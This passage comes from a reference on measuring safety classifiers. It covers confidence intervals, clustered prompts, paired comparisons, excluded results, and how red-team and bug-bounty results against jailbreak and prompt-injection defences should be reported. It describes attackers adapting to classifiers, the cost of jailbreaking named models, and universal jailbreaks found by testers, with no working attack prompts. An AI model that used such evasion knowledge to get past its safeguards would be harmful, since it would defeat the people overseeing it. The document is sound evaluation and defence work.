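If a classifier's true false positive rate is *p*, the probability that it raises no false alarm on *n* independent benign prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the limit of about 3/*n* applied earlier to unflagged outputs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 benign prompts without a false alarm, the true rate could still be 1%, and after 3,000 it could still be 0.1%. (The rule puts all 5% of the risk at the upper end. The Wilson interval splits it between the two ends, so its upper limit is slightly higher, at about 3.8/*n*.)

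A developer who wants to claim a false positive rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. With one false alarm, the developer needs about 4,700 prompts, and with two, about 6,300. A classifier has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were 0.05%, it would have only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 3,000 benign prompts.

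Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to harmful outputs from AI models. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 prompts with no harmful output. Kaur also calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as likely as one with a rate of 0.1% to produce no harmful output on 520 prompts, so a clean result is weak evidence of a small improvement. Likewise, finding no false positives on 520 benign prompts is almost no evidence that an update has halved a false positive rate of 0.1%.

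### Choosing the numbers in advance

To estimate a rate to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs roughly this many prompts:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the rate the evaluator expects. Evaluators have to apply the formula twice, because they can use only attacks to estimate sensitivity and only benign prompts to estimate the false positive rate.

| Quantity | Expected value | Margin | Prompts needed |
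|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | ±5 points | 140 attacks |
| Sensitivity | 90% | ±2 points | 865 attacks |
| False positive rate | 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,500 benign prompts |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | ±0.05 points | 15,400 benign prompts |

A test set of 1,000 prompts might be more than enough for one row and far too small for another. The formula uses the normal approximation, so it's a rough guide when the evaluator expects only a few errors.

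An evaluator who samples from traffic, instead of collecting attacks separately, must also allow for prevalence. If one prompt in ten is an attack, finding 865 attacks takes about 8,650 prompts. In a clinical example from Cohen and colleagues, researchers studying scans for bowel polyps planned to recruit about 600 people and expected 12% of them, or about 72, to have polyps of the relevant size. With an expected sensitivity of 80%, the formula gives a margin of about nine percentage points (the researchers said eight).

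Sometimes the company has a minimum sensitivity in mind. Bachmann, Puhan and colleagues (2006) advise in *Sample sizes of studies on diagnostic accuracy* that if a decision requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, the lower end of the confidence interval should be at least 90%. A classifier that catches 133 of 140 attacks (95%) just meets that condition. But a classifier whose true sensitivity is 95% would catch fewer than 133 about half the time, and so fail. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 240 attacks.

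None of these calculations covers mistakes in how the evaluator chose or labelled the prompts. If the prompts come from an unrepresentative source, adding more of them narrows the interval without correcting the bias. The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of LLM judge and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that in tests on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for such choices.

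### How large published studies are

The official test split of deepset's injection dataset has 116 prompts, 60 of them injections. The other five official test sets that Fomin used each have between 2,000 and about 27,700 prompts. On deepset's split, its own detector missed one injection and raised no false alarms, but the interval for its sensitivity is 91% to 99.7%, and its false positive rate on similar prompts could have been about 5%.

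Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, tested a classifier for Chinese questions about law and compliance. It raised one false alarm on 238 benign prompts, a rate of 0.42%, and Chen gives a Wilson interval of 0.07% to 2.34%. A company could not tell from this test whether to expect one false alarm in 1,400 benign prompts or one in 43. Chen also reports a false positive rate of 0.00% from a live test of the full system, but that test had only 48 benign prompts, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6%. The live result is therefore weaker evidence of a low false positive rate than the 0.42%.

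Bachmann and colleagues examined 43 diagnostic-accuracy studies that eight leading journals published in 2002. The median study had 118 participants, about as many as deepset's test split has prompts, and the median number with the disease was 49. If a test detects 40 of 49 cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 68% to 91%. Only two of the 43 studies reported calculating a sample size in advance.

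Larger surveys found similar median sample sizes, with 100 participants per study across the 756 studies in *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies* and 87 across the 859 in *Small-study effects and time trends in diagnostic test accuracy meta-analyses*. The second survey found no sign that small studies exaggerate accuracy. Larger studies reported slightly higher accuracy, though the difference could have been chance. The main problem with small studies seems to be imprecision.

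Sample size planning has improved only slightly. *Sample size and precision of estimates in studies of depression screening* covers 106 studies published between 2018 and 2021, of which 12 described a usable sample size calculation. In more than half of the studies with enough data to check, the interval for sensitivity was at least 21 percentage points wide.

Medicine's sample-size formulas are therefore a better guide than its published studies. Classifier evaluators also have less excuse for small samples, at least of benign prompts, because running another thousand prompts costs far less than recruiting another thousand patients.

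### Many variants of a few requests

A large test set can contain less information than its size suggests. An evaluator might write 50 harmful requests and have a program produce 20 variants of each by changing the wording, the language or the disguise. That makes 1,000 attacks, but a classifier that catches one variant of a request will probably catch many of the others. This violates the assumption in the formulas above that each prompt's result is independent of the rest.

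The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of variants per request and *ρ* is the within-cluster correlation. The correlation is 0 if two variants of one request are no more likely to share a result than any other two attacks, and 1 if the classifier catches either all or none of each request's variants. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

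With 20 variants per request and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 attacks provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. If the classifier catches 900 of them, the interval is 88% to 92% when the attacks are treated as independent, but roughly 82% to 95% when correctly adjusted for the correlation.

Adding more variants of each request barely helps. With 100 variants per request, the test set grows to 5,000 attacks, but the effective sample size rises only from 95 to 99. It can never exceed 100, the number of requests divided by the correlation. Writing another 50 requests with 20 variants each would instead double it from 95 to 190.

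Miller measured the effect on public question sets for language models. On a set of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, allowing for the clusters made the standard error 1.9 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. Neither test is a classifier evaluation, and variants of an attack could be more or less alike than translations of a maths problem.

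#### Resampling whole clusters

An evaluator can get a better interval without knowing the correlation by using a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 50 requests at random from the original 50, allowing repeats. Each time it draws a request, it includes all of that request's variants. It then calculates the sensitivity of this new set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

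In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) used this method to evaluate models that check a coding agent's proposed actions against a list of rules. The 1,108 test actions came from 44 "families", each based on one scenario, and Beno resampled whole families. With examples and counterexamples added to the rules, a model called Jev 1.14 interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions instead of 77, a fall of 25.8 percentage points, with an interval of 13.2 to 40.8 points. Treating the 252 actions as independent would have given an interval of about 20 to 32 points, less than half as wide.

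The bootstrap gives only rough intervals when there are few groups to resample. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which tests a guardrail for AI agents, resamples 12 groups of attacks and 24 groups of legitimate replies. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations with clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

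The method also fails if a classifier raises no false alarms, because every resampled set will also have none. The evaluator can use the rule of three instead, but must decide whether to count replies or templates. The guardrail test had 192 legitimate replies, eight from each of 24 templates. With no false alarms on such a set, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 1.6% if the replies were independent, and about 12% if all eight replies from a template always had the same result.

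### Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts

Suppose an evaluator runs two classifiers on the same 400 independent attacks. Classifier A catches 360 (90%, with an interval of 87% to 93%) and classifier B catches 372 (93%, with an interval of 90% to 95%). The evaluator can compare the results prompt by prompt, which may reveal a difference between the classifiers even though their intervals overlap.

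| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 356 | 4 |
| A misses | 16 | 24 |

McNemar's test uses only the 20 attacks on which the classifiers disagree and leaves out the 380 on which they agree. If the classifiers were equally sensitive, each of the 20 would be as likely to be caught by A alone as by B alone, like a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as the observed 16 to 4 in B's favour would then happen only about 1.2% of the time, so B is probably better. Treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of attacks would raise that figure to about 13%.

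The overall percentages are not enough to run this test. If A alone had caught 24 attacks and B alone had caught 36, the sensitivities would still be 90% and 93%, but the split could easily be due to chance. Papers that compare classifiers should therefore publish the four counts. Cohen and colleagues also recommend reporting the size of the difference with a paired interval, since a p-value does not measure how much better one test is. In the original example, B catches 3 percentage points more attacks, with an interval of about 0.8 to 5.2 points.

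Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. An evaluator who tests both classifiers on the same attacks needs about 430 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a difference like this one. Testing each classifier on a separate set of attacks would take about 1,350 per classifier for the same chance.

Chen used McNemar's test to compare the accuracy of the new classifier with that of an older one on 607 prompts. The published statistic and error counts imply that the new classifier alone was right on 24 prompts and the old one alone on three. For false positives, Chen used Fisher's exact test, which is meant for two separate groups, even though both classifiers were tested on the same 238 benign prompts. The old classifier raised 14 false alarms and the new one raised one, a gap large enough that a paired test would also find strong evidence of an improvement.

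McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 16 attacks that only B caught were all variants of one request, they would be closer to one independent observation than to 16. Beno handled this by resampling the same prompt families for both versions of the rules. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes both paired and clustered comparisons.

Language models that generate their verdicts may answer differently when the same prompt is run again, which adds another source of variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in paired comparisons of language models, this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs of each prompt reduces it, but the repeated runs don't count as extra prompts.

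### Many subgroups

Dividing a test set by attack type or language creates many small comparisons, and some will look striking by chance. If a classifier is equally sensitive to 20 types of attack and an evaluator tests each for a difference at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ. With a true sensitivity of 90% and 50 attacks of each type, the lowest of the 20 measured sensitivities would be about 81% on average, which a developer might mistake for a real weakness and spend weeks trying to fix.

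Clinical researchers often report results for subgroups without planning for them. Bachmann and colleagues found that 20 of the 43 studies they reviewed reported subgroup results, for a median of four subgroups each, and that none had accounted for those subgroups when choosing its sample size. Splitting 49 patients into four equal groups leaves about 12 in each. If a test detects 11 of 12 cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 65% to 99%.

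STARD calls for separating planned subgroup analyses from those added after seeing the data. Evaluators can also apply a stricter standard to each comparison, most simply by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. An unplanned result about one type of attack is still a reason to collect more attacks of that type and test again.

### Results that drop out

These calculations assume that every prompt receives a verdict, but some requests time out and some prompts exceed the classifier's length limit. A language model may also return text that the evaluator's software can't interpret as a verdict. Evaluators discard other prompts because reviewers can't agree on a label. Medical tests have similar failures, such as a biopsy needle that collects no usable cells. Cohen and colleagues cite reports of inconclusive results in up to 40% of cases.

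Under STARD, authors should explain how they handled such results and draw a flow diagram. The diagram starts with everyone who might have entered the study, shows how many dropped out at each stage and why, and ends with the counts in the two-by-two table. QUADAS-3 reviewers also draw one for each study they assess, according to the University of Bristol. Here is a flow diagram for an invented classifier evaluation.

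```
1,600 prompts collected
  |
  |--> 30 discarded: reviewers could not agree on a label
  |
1,570 prompts labelled
  |
  |-------------------------------|
  |                               |
580 attacks                     990 benign prompts
  |                               |
  |--> 40 over length limit       |--> 20 over length limit
  |--> 25 timed out               |--> 15 timed out
  |--> 15 unreadable verdicts     |-->  5 unreadable verdicts
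  |                               |
500 with a verdict              950 with a verdict
  |--> 475 flagged                |-->  19 flagged
  |-->  25 passed                 |--> 931 passed
```

An evaluator who counted only the prompts with a verdict would report a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2.0%. Users' experience would depend on what the system does when the classifier returns no verdict.

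| Treatment of the 120 prompts without a verdict | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 475/500 = 95% | 19/950 = 2.0% |
| Let them through | 475/580 = 82% | 19/990 = 1.9% |
| Block them | 555/580 = 96% | 59/990 = 6.0% |
| Count them all as errors | 475/580 = 82% | 59/990 = 6.0% |

A company that lets unchecked prompts through would miss more than three times as many attacks as would be expected from the published figure. A company that blocks them would keep the high sensitivity but triple its false alarms. No company would get both 95% sensitivity and a 2.0% false-alarm rate. Cohen and colleagues call the last row the worst-case scenario, and it is useful when the evaluator doesn't know how the classifier's customers handle failures.

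The 30 discarded prompts are disputed cases like those discussed earlier. The diagram shows how many there are, so a reader can calculate how much they might change the result.

#### Inputs that the system cuts short

Some systems cut a long input to fit the limit and classify what remains. They still return a verdict, so nothing appears to be missing. Beno tested this by cutting actions longer than 16 KiB (about 16,000 characters of plain English text) to that length. On 19 of the 21 models tested, the share of hazards detected fell by 9 to 39 percentage points, and for ten models it fell from 100% to 65.2%. Only 20 actions were long enough to include, so the size of the loss is uncertain. An evaluator should report the number of shortened inputs in the flow diagram and their results separately.

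#### Comparing exclusions with the number of attacks

Beno counted a provider's errors on hazardous actions as misses, which prevents an unreliable service from looking better than it is. However, the results leave out 373 of the 25,484 labels in the main test, mostly because there was too little evidence to tell whether an action broke a rule or because the rule did not clearly apply. These exclusions are only 1.5% of all labels, but there are nearly a quarter as many of them as there are labels that marked a hazard (1,610). If all 373 had been hazards that Jev 1.14 missed, its sensitivity would have been 80% instead of 98%. This extreme is very unlikely, but it shows how a small share of exclusions can greatly change sensitivity when hazards are a small share of the test.

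Chen's live test began with 150 prompts and left out 20 open-ended questions that had no yes-or-no label. A deployed classifier would still have to pass or block such questions. If all 20 were harmless and the classifier had blocked them, its false positive rate would have been 20 out of 68, or 29%, instead of zero.

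## Attackers who adapt: what red-team results measure

The comparison with medicine is weakest when attackers adapt. A clinical researcher can treat the patients in a study as a sample of future patients, because tumours do not change in response to how the test works. But people who want to get past a safety classifier can see which prompts it blocks, guess why and write different ones.

A detection rate on a fixed test set measures performance on attacks written before the evaluator collected them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% of attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases when the testing was adapted to the defences.

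### Sensitivity depends on how long the attacker tries

Sensitivity is an average over a mix of attacks, but a persistent attacker chooses which attacks to use. If a classifier caught 99% of the attacks in a benchmark and each new attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Attackers who learn from each refusal could need fewer attempts.

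An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past the classifier can reuse it, and the classifier's sensitivity to that prompt may be close to zero. If the attacker publishes the prompt and copies make up a fifth of next month's attacks, overall sensitivity falls from 99% to about 79%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

No single figure can therefore describe the classifier's sensitivity to attackers who keep trying. An evaluator can still measure how many attackers of a given skill succeed within a given number of attempts, hours or dollars. The result can differ greatly from a detection rate, as it did in the email contest described earlier.

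### Pathogens that escape a test

Some pathogens change in ways that make a test miss them. Most rapid tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite behind most malaria deaths, detect a protein called HRP2, and some parasites have lost the gene for it. Clinics treat patients who test positive, which kills the parasites the test detects. Patients whose parasites lack the gene may go home untreated and infect more people.

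Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, studied 12,572 people with malaria symptoms near Ethiopia's borders. They estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because the parasites lacked the gene for HRP2, with regional figures from 1.1% to 14.9%. The DNA beside the deletion was nearly identical across these parasites, which suggests that one lineage had spread recently and quickly. Testing may not be the only cause everywhere, since parasites without the gene also emerged in parts of Peru that had never relied on HRP2 tests.

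A new strain of chlamydia made Sweden's epidemic look smaller because it had lost the piece of DNA that tests from Abbott and Roche detected. Between early 2004 and early 2006, the share of chlamydia tests that came back positive fell from 7.8% to 6.7% in counties that used those tests, but barely changed in counties that used a test from Becton Dickinson. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) found that the new strain caused 20% to 64% of cases in counties that had used the Abbott or Roche tests and 7% to 19% in the others. It cites an estimate of about 8,000 missed cases in 2006. A company that tracks only its classifier's flag rate could similarly mistake a successful new jailbreak for a fall in attacks.

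#### What health agencies do about it

Health agencies tie their warnings to a particular test. After a Finnish report of another chlamydia variant in 2019, the manufacturer of the affected test told laboratories which negative samples to recheck using a related test with a different genetic target. *Prevalence of new variants of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* estimated that fewer than 0.003% of people tested in England had the variants found there.

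Monitoring for new variants also continues after a test is on the market. *Single-Point Mutations in the N Gene of SARS-CoV-2* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration advises developers of COVID-19 tests to routinely monitor mutations in the virus. For malaria, WHO (2026) recommends that countries change tests when HRP2 deletions cause more than 5% of cases to be missed. In the worst-affected parts of the Horn of Africa, the share of cases missed has reached 80%.

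Companies can likewise attach each claim to a classifier version, decide in advance what miss rate would force a replacement, and check a sample of traffic with a second classifier that works differently. Feleke and colleagues found suspicious infections in a similar way, by testing every patient for a second parasite protein as well as HRP2. Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for falciparum malaria, 361 were positive only for the second protein.

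Attackers can adapt to a classifier much faster than malaria parasites adapt to a diagnostic test. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* (Watson, Tran and colleagues, 2025) models how long the share of malaria cases missed would take to rise from 1% to 5% under continued HRP2 testing. In the model, most regions in 20 countries would reach 5% within six years, while some regions with the most malaria would take over 40. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes new jailbreak techniques appearing within days. Attackers can also change a prompt deliberately, whereas parasites depend on chance mutations.

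### Athletes who plan around the test

Doping is closer to jailbreaking in this respect, because athletes know that officials may test them and can plan accordingly. Anti-doping agencies store samples and test them again when better methods become available. The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) describes the reanalysis of 2,727 samples, which uncovered 73 rule violations. Most involved steroids that laboratories detected with a method that did not exist in 2012. The agency chose samples partly by risk, so these figures do not show what share of all athletes doped.

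A developer could likewise run each new classifier on stored traffic, if its privacy rules allow storage, and have people review what the old version had passed. This would help estimate past misses and identify accounts to ban. It would do less to undo the harm, because a company cannot take back instructions for making a weapon the way sports officials can take back a medal.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure when the people being tested hide what they do, as athletes who dope do. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics, 0.5% of test results were positive, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) compared two anonymous survey methods used with athletes at the event. The estimates of doping in the previous year were 43.6% and 21.2%, the second with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 33%. Even a precise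 survey would not give the tests' sensitivity, because an athlete could have doped months earlier and have nothing detectable left when tested.

An athlete also gets far less practice against the test than many attackers get against a classifier. Someone with access to a chatbot may be able to send thousands of prompts and see immediately which ones it refuses.

### What red-teaming measures

In red-teaming, people try to break a system with its developer's permission. The results come from particular testers attacking a particular system, so each measure depends on the testers and the rest of the system as well as the classifier.

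| Measure | What else affects it |
|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | Whether testers send many small variations or a few carefully planned prompts |
| Time to first success | How many people are testing, what they already know, and luck |
| Hours or money spent | How testers record their time, and which automated tools they have |
| Share of testers who succeed | Their skill, the rewards, and when they give up |

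AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Finding such a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. Reporting only "broken" or "not broken" would hide this evidence of progress.

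However, a ratio of two discovery times can be very uncertain. If each time came from a single discovery, and discoveries occurred at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval for a 40-fold increase would run from about 1-fold to 1,600-fold. Repeating the exercise with several independent teams would narrow the interval.

An attacker's effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. The testers did not break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with the methods and resources they used, but a better-funded team might.

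The choice of testers can reverse a red-team result. In a bounty programme for one of Anthropic's systems, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight target questions in the required detail. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Anthropic's vulnerability counts

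Cunningham and colleagues compare four successive systems by their rate of "high-risk vulnerabilities". These are attacks that each obtain answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counts only if it scores at least half as well on a grading rubric as one from a model without safeguards.

The paper's comparison table gives rates without confidence intervals. The last column here adds exact 95% Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare events.

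| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe followed by a combined probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

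The method finds the lowest and highest expected counts at which the observed count would still be plausible. For the last system, an expected count of 0.025 would produce one or more vulnerabilities 2.5% of the time, and an expected count of 5.57 would produce one or none 2.5% of the time. Dividing both expected counts by 198 gives the interval per thousand queries.

A rate of 0.015 per thousand is inside all four intervals. As with detection rates, overlapping intervals do not show whether the systems differ, so the systems need a direct comparison. The first and last systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the last received 22% of their combined queries. If the two were equally vulnerable, the last would have one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. The first system's measured rate is 3.7 times the last's, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.6 to 160, so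 the last system could be far more robust than the first or somewhat less robust.

Comparing all four systems gives a similar result. If they shared one underlying rate, counts at least this uneven would occur roughly a quarter of the time. There is a stronger hint that the three later systems together improved on the first, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against the first system's 13 in 695,000. If the rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the later systems would occur about 4% of the time. But that grouping is one of several possible comparisons, and it doesn't show how the three rank against each other.

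The paper describes the last system as the most robust of the four, which may be true, but these counts do not establish it. Even if the true rates of the first and last systems differed as much as the measured rates, Anthropic would need roughly 900,000 queries on each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

#### Why queries are not independent trials

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the Poisson calculation treats every query as an independent chance of success at a constant rate. Testers sent the last system about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. At that pace, many queries were probably small variations on earlier ones. A tester may also need many failed queries to learn what the classifier blocks before one succeeds.

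Discoveries can also cluster, because a tester who finds one successful technique may turn it into several attacks. If vulnerabilities typically came in pairs, the first system's interval would widen to about 0.007 to 0.040. With counts for each tester, an evaluator could resample whole testers, as with the groups of related prompts discussed earlier, though one vulnerability would still be too few for that method.

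The number of queries depends partly on the rules. For the last two systems, Anthropic stopped deducting queries from testers' credits, which may have encouraged testers to send more queries per idea. It also gave them sample questions and grading rubrics, replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Some of these changes could raise the discovery rate and others lower it. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the switch to Opus 4 made little difference.

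The classifier itself affected the number of queries counted. To exclude people using the programme for other purposes, Anthropic counted only queries from users with more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier could push more users over that threshold, which would increase the number of queries counted and lower the apparent vulnerability rate. The threshold could also exclude queries from skilled testers who rarely triggered a refusal.

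#### Hours have similar problems

The one vulnerability in the last system took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that this was the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 would average just over two hours. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that measures other than the discovery rate depend more on the amount of red-teaming.

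The 30-hour figure also leaves out the time spent by testers who tried and failed. Together, all the testers made one discovery in 1,736 hours, with a Poisson interval from one in about 310 hours to one in about 69,000. Clinical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use survival analysis to include the time those patients were observed. Red-team evaluators could do the same for testers who gave up, if they recorded everyone's hours.

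### Reporting accuracy, effort and an expiry date

Developers should publish both the red-team result and the classifier's accuracy on a defined sample, because neither can replace the other. The example below shows how this might look for a hypothetical classifier.

| Item | Published result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Flagged 372 of 400 independent attacks from a named collection: 93% (95% interval 90% to 95%) |
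| False positive rate | Flagged 12 of 12,000 independent benign prompts from the company's traffic: 0.10% (0.06% to 0.17%) |
| Red-team effort | 20 experienced testers spent 600 hours, with rewards of up to $20,000 and no access to the classifier's scores |
| Red-team result | Three testers each found one working attack, the first after 22 hours |
| Valid until | Three months after testing, or the first material change to the system |

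The sensitivity figure lets a buyer compare classifiers on the same known attacks, and the false positive rate helps predict how often ordinary users will have their prompts blocked. The red-team result gives some idea of how much work a determined attacker would need to break the classifier. A developer should not combine these three results into one score, since a classifier can get better at detecting known attacks without becoming harder to break.

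When a red-team result expires is a matter of judgement, and medicine offers no standard period. Ming and colleagues report 15 new threat scenarios in two months at the security company Sangfor. At that pace, about 45 new scenarios would have appeared since a six-month-old test. Sangfor's scenarios include gambling and misinformation as well as new jailbreaks, so a classifier with a narrower purpose might encounter fewer. A company can set its own expiry date by testing its classifier on newly collected attacks every month. If sensitivity starts at 95%, falls by two percentage points a month and must stay above 90%, the result is useful for about two and a half months.

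Both sets of results should lapse early if the developer changes the classifier, its threshold or the model it protects, or if someone publishes a working bypass. Changes to the surrounding software matter too, because Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks. The developer should recheck the false positive rate after any update, even one meant only to catch a new attack.

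At each renewal, the evaluator should test the classifier on both old and newly collected attacks and report the results separately. Results on the old attacks can show whether an update has brought back a weakness the developer had fixed, while results on the new ones show how well the classifier detects newer attacks. A fresh round of red-teaming is still necessary, and if the developer wants to claim an improvement, the testers, rewards and rules should be as similar as possible to those in the previous round.

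## A proposed reporting checklist

STARD-AI covers most of what a reader needs to know about how an evaluator tested a safety classifier, but it has no items on red-teaming or on near-copies of test prompts in the training data. The 20 items below adapt it to safety classifiers. They are this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested whether using them improves reporting.

The example sentences all describe the hypothetical classifier from the end of the previous section, which screens emails for an AI agent. It flagged 372 of 400 attacks and 12 of 12,000 benign prompts. Asterisks mark a minimum set of seven items. Anyone who publishes headline figures from different sets of prompts should complete the checklist separately for each figure.

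### Purpose and prompts

| Item | What to report | Clinical basis | Failure it exposes | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | What the classifier screens and what happens after a flag | STARD-AI 3, 34 | A company uses results from a first-stage filter to justify automatic blocking | "The classifier screens 40,000 emails a day before an AI agent opens them, and users decide what to do with flagged emails." |
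| 2. Target condition* | What counts as an attack, and the unit of counting | QUADAS-3, target condition | Two vendors count different things as attacks | "An attack is text that someone put in an email to make the agent do something its user did not request, whether or not the agent obeys. Each email counts once." |
| 3. Attacks* | Source, dates, selection rule and mix of types | STARD-AI 7–11, 26a | Easy attacks inflate sensitivity | "The 400 attacks come from a public contest in June 2026. Half give the agent direct instructions and half disguise them." |
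| 4. Benign prompts* | Source, dates, sampling method and share that resemble attacks | STARD-AI 7–11, 26b, 28 | Small talk hides false alarms on security questions | "The 12,000 benign emails are a random sample of those the agent opened in September 2026, and 300 of them discuss security." |

According to *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, item 7 is one of four older STARD items that STARD-AI revised. It covers the rules for including and excluding both participants and data. For the email classifier, the participant rules might exclude employees who opted out of testing, and the data rules might exclude emails containing only images. Both can change the results, so the evaluator should state them separately.

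### Labels

| Item | What to report | Clinical basis | Failure it exposes | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Reference standard* | Who or what assigned the labels, under what instructions, and how often the labellers agreed | STARD-AI 12, 16a–c | Labelling mistakes count as the classifier's mistakes, or hide them | "Two security specialists labelled 412 candidate attacks and agreed that 400 were attacks." |
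| 6. Blinding | Whether the labellers saw the classifier's verdicts, and whether a related model helped to label | STARD-AI 17b; QUADAS-3, target condition | The classifier influences the labels used to judge it | "Neither of the two specialists saw the classifier's scores, and no AI model assigned labels." |
| 7. Verification | The share of flagged and of unflagged cases that people checked, and how the evaluator chose them | QUADAS-3, target condition; STARD-AI 24 | Missed attacks stay out of the count | "Reviewers read all 12 flagged emails and a random 1,000 of the other 11,988, and found no attacks." |

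If an LLM judge assigned the labels, item 5 should include the judge's version, prompt and cut-off, and its error rates on a sample that people checked. STARD-AI item 16c covers the cut-off for the reference standard, which authors can easily forget when they focus on the index test. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 gives different labels depending on whether a 3 counts as harmful.

The evaluator left out 12 emails that the specialists disagreed about. If all 12 were attacks, the classifier's sensitivity would be between 90% and 93%, depending on how many of them it flagged. An evaluator can add that range to the example sentence in a few words.

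### The classifier and its threshold

| Item | What to report | Clinical basis | Failure it exposes | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Version* | Name, version, date, input format and length limit | STARD-AI 13, 15a | A reader applies the results to a different classifier or configuration | "Version 2.3, released on 14 August 2026, reads the first 30,000 characters of each email." |
| 9. Overlap | How the evaluator separated related prompts, and which sources supplied both development and test data | STARD-AI 15b, 29 | The classifier recognises familiar material | "A similarity check removed 30 of 442 candidate attacks. The contest supplied no development data, but the threshold and test emails come from the same company." |
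| 10. Threshold* | Its value, the data used to set it, the date, and how many versions the developer ran on the test data | STARD-AI 15c; QUADAS-3, index test | The developer tuned the classifier on the test set | "The developer fixed the threshold at 0.82 on 1 September 2026, using 20,000 emails from August, and tested one version once." |

Item 9 will often contain an admission like this one: "This classifier's false positive rate comes from the same company that supplied the threshold data, so another company should expect a different rate."

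### Results

| Item | What to report | Clinical basis | Failure it exposes | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11. Sample size | The planned numbers of attacks and benign prompts, with reasons | STARD-AI 22 | The test is too small to support the claim | "The plan required at least 385 attacks, for a margin of three percentage points around an expected sensitivity of 90%." |
| 12. Flow diagram | What happened to every prompt, including timeouts, shortened inputs and disputed labels | STARD-AI 19, 20, 24; QUADAS-3, analysis | Difficult cases disappear | "Three of the 400 attacks timed out and count as misses, because the system lets unchecked emails through." |
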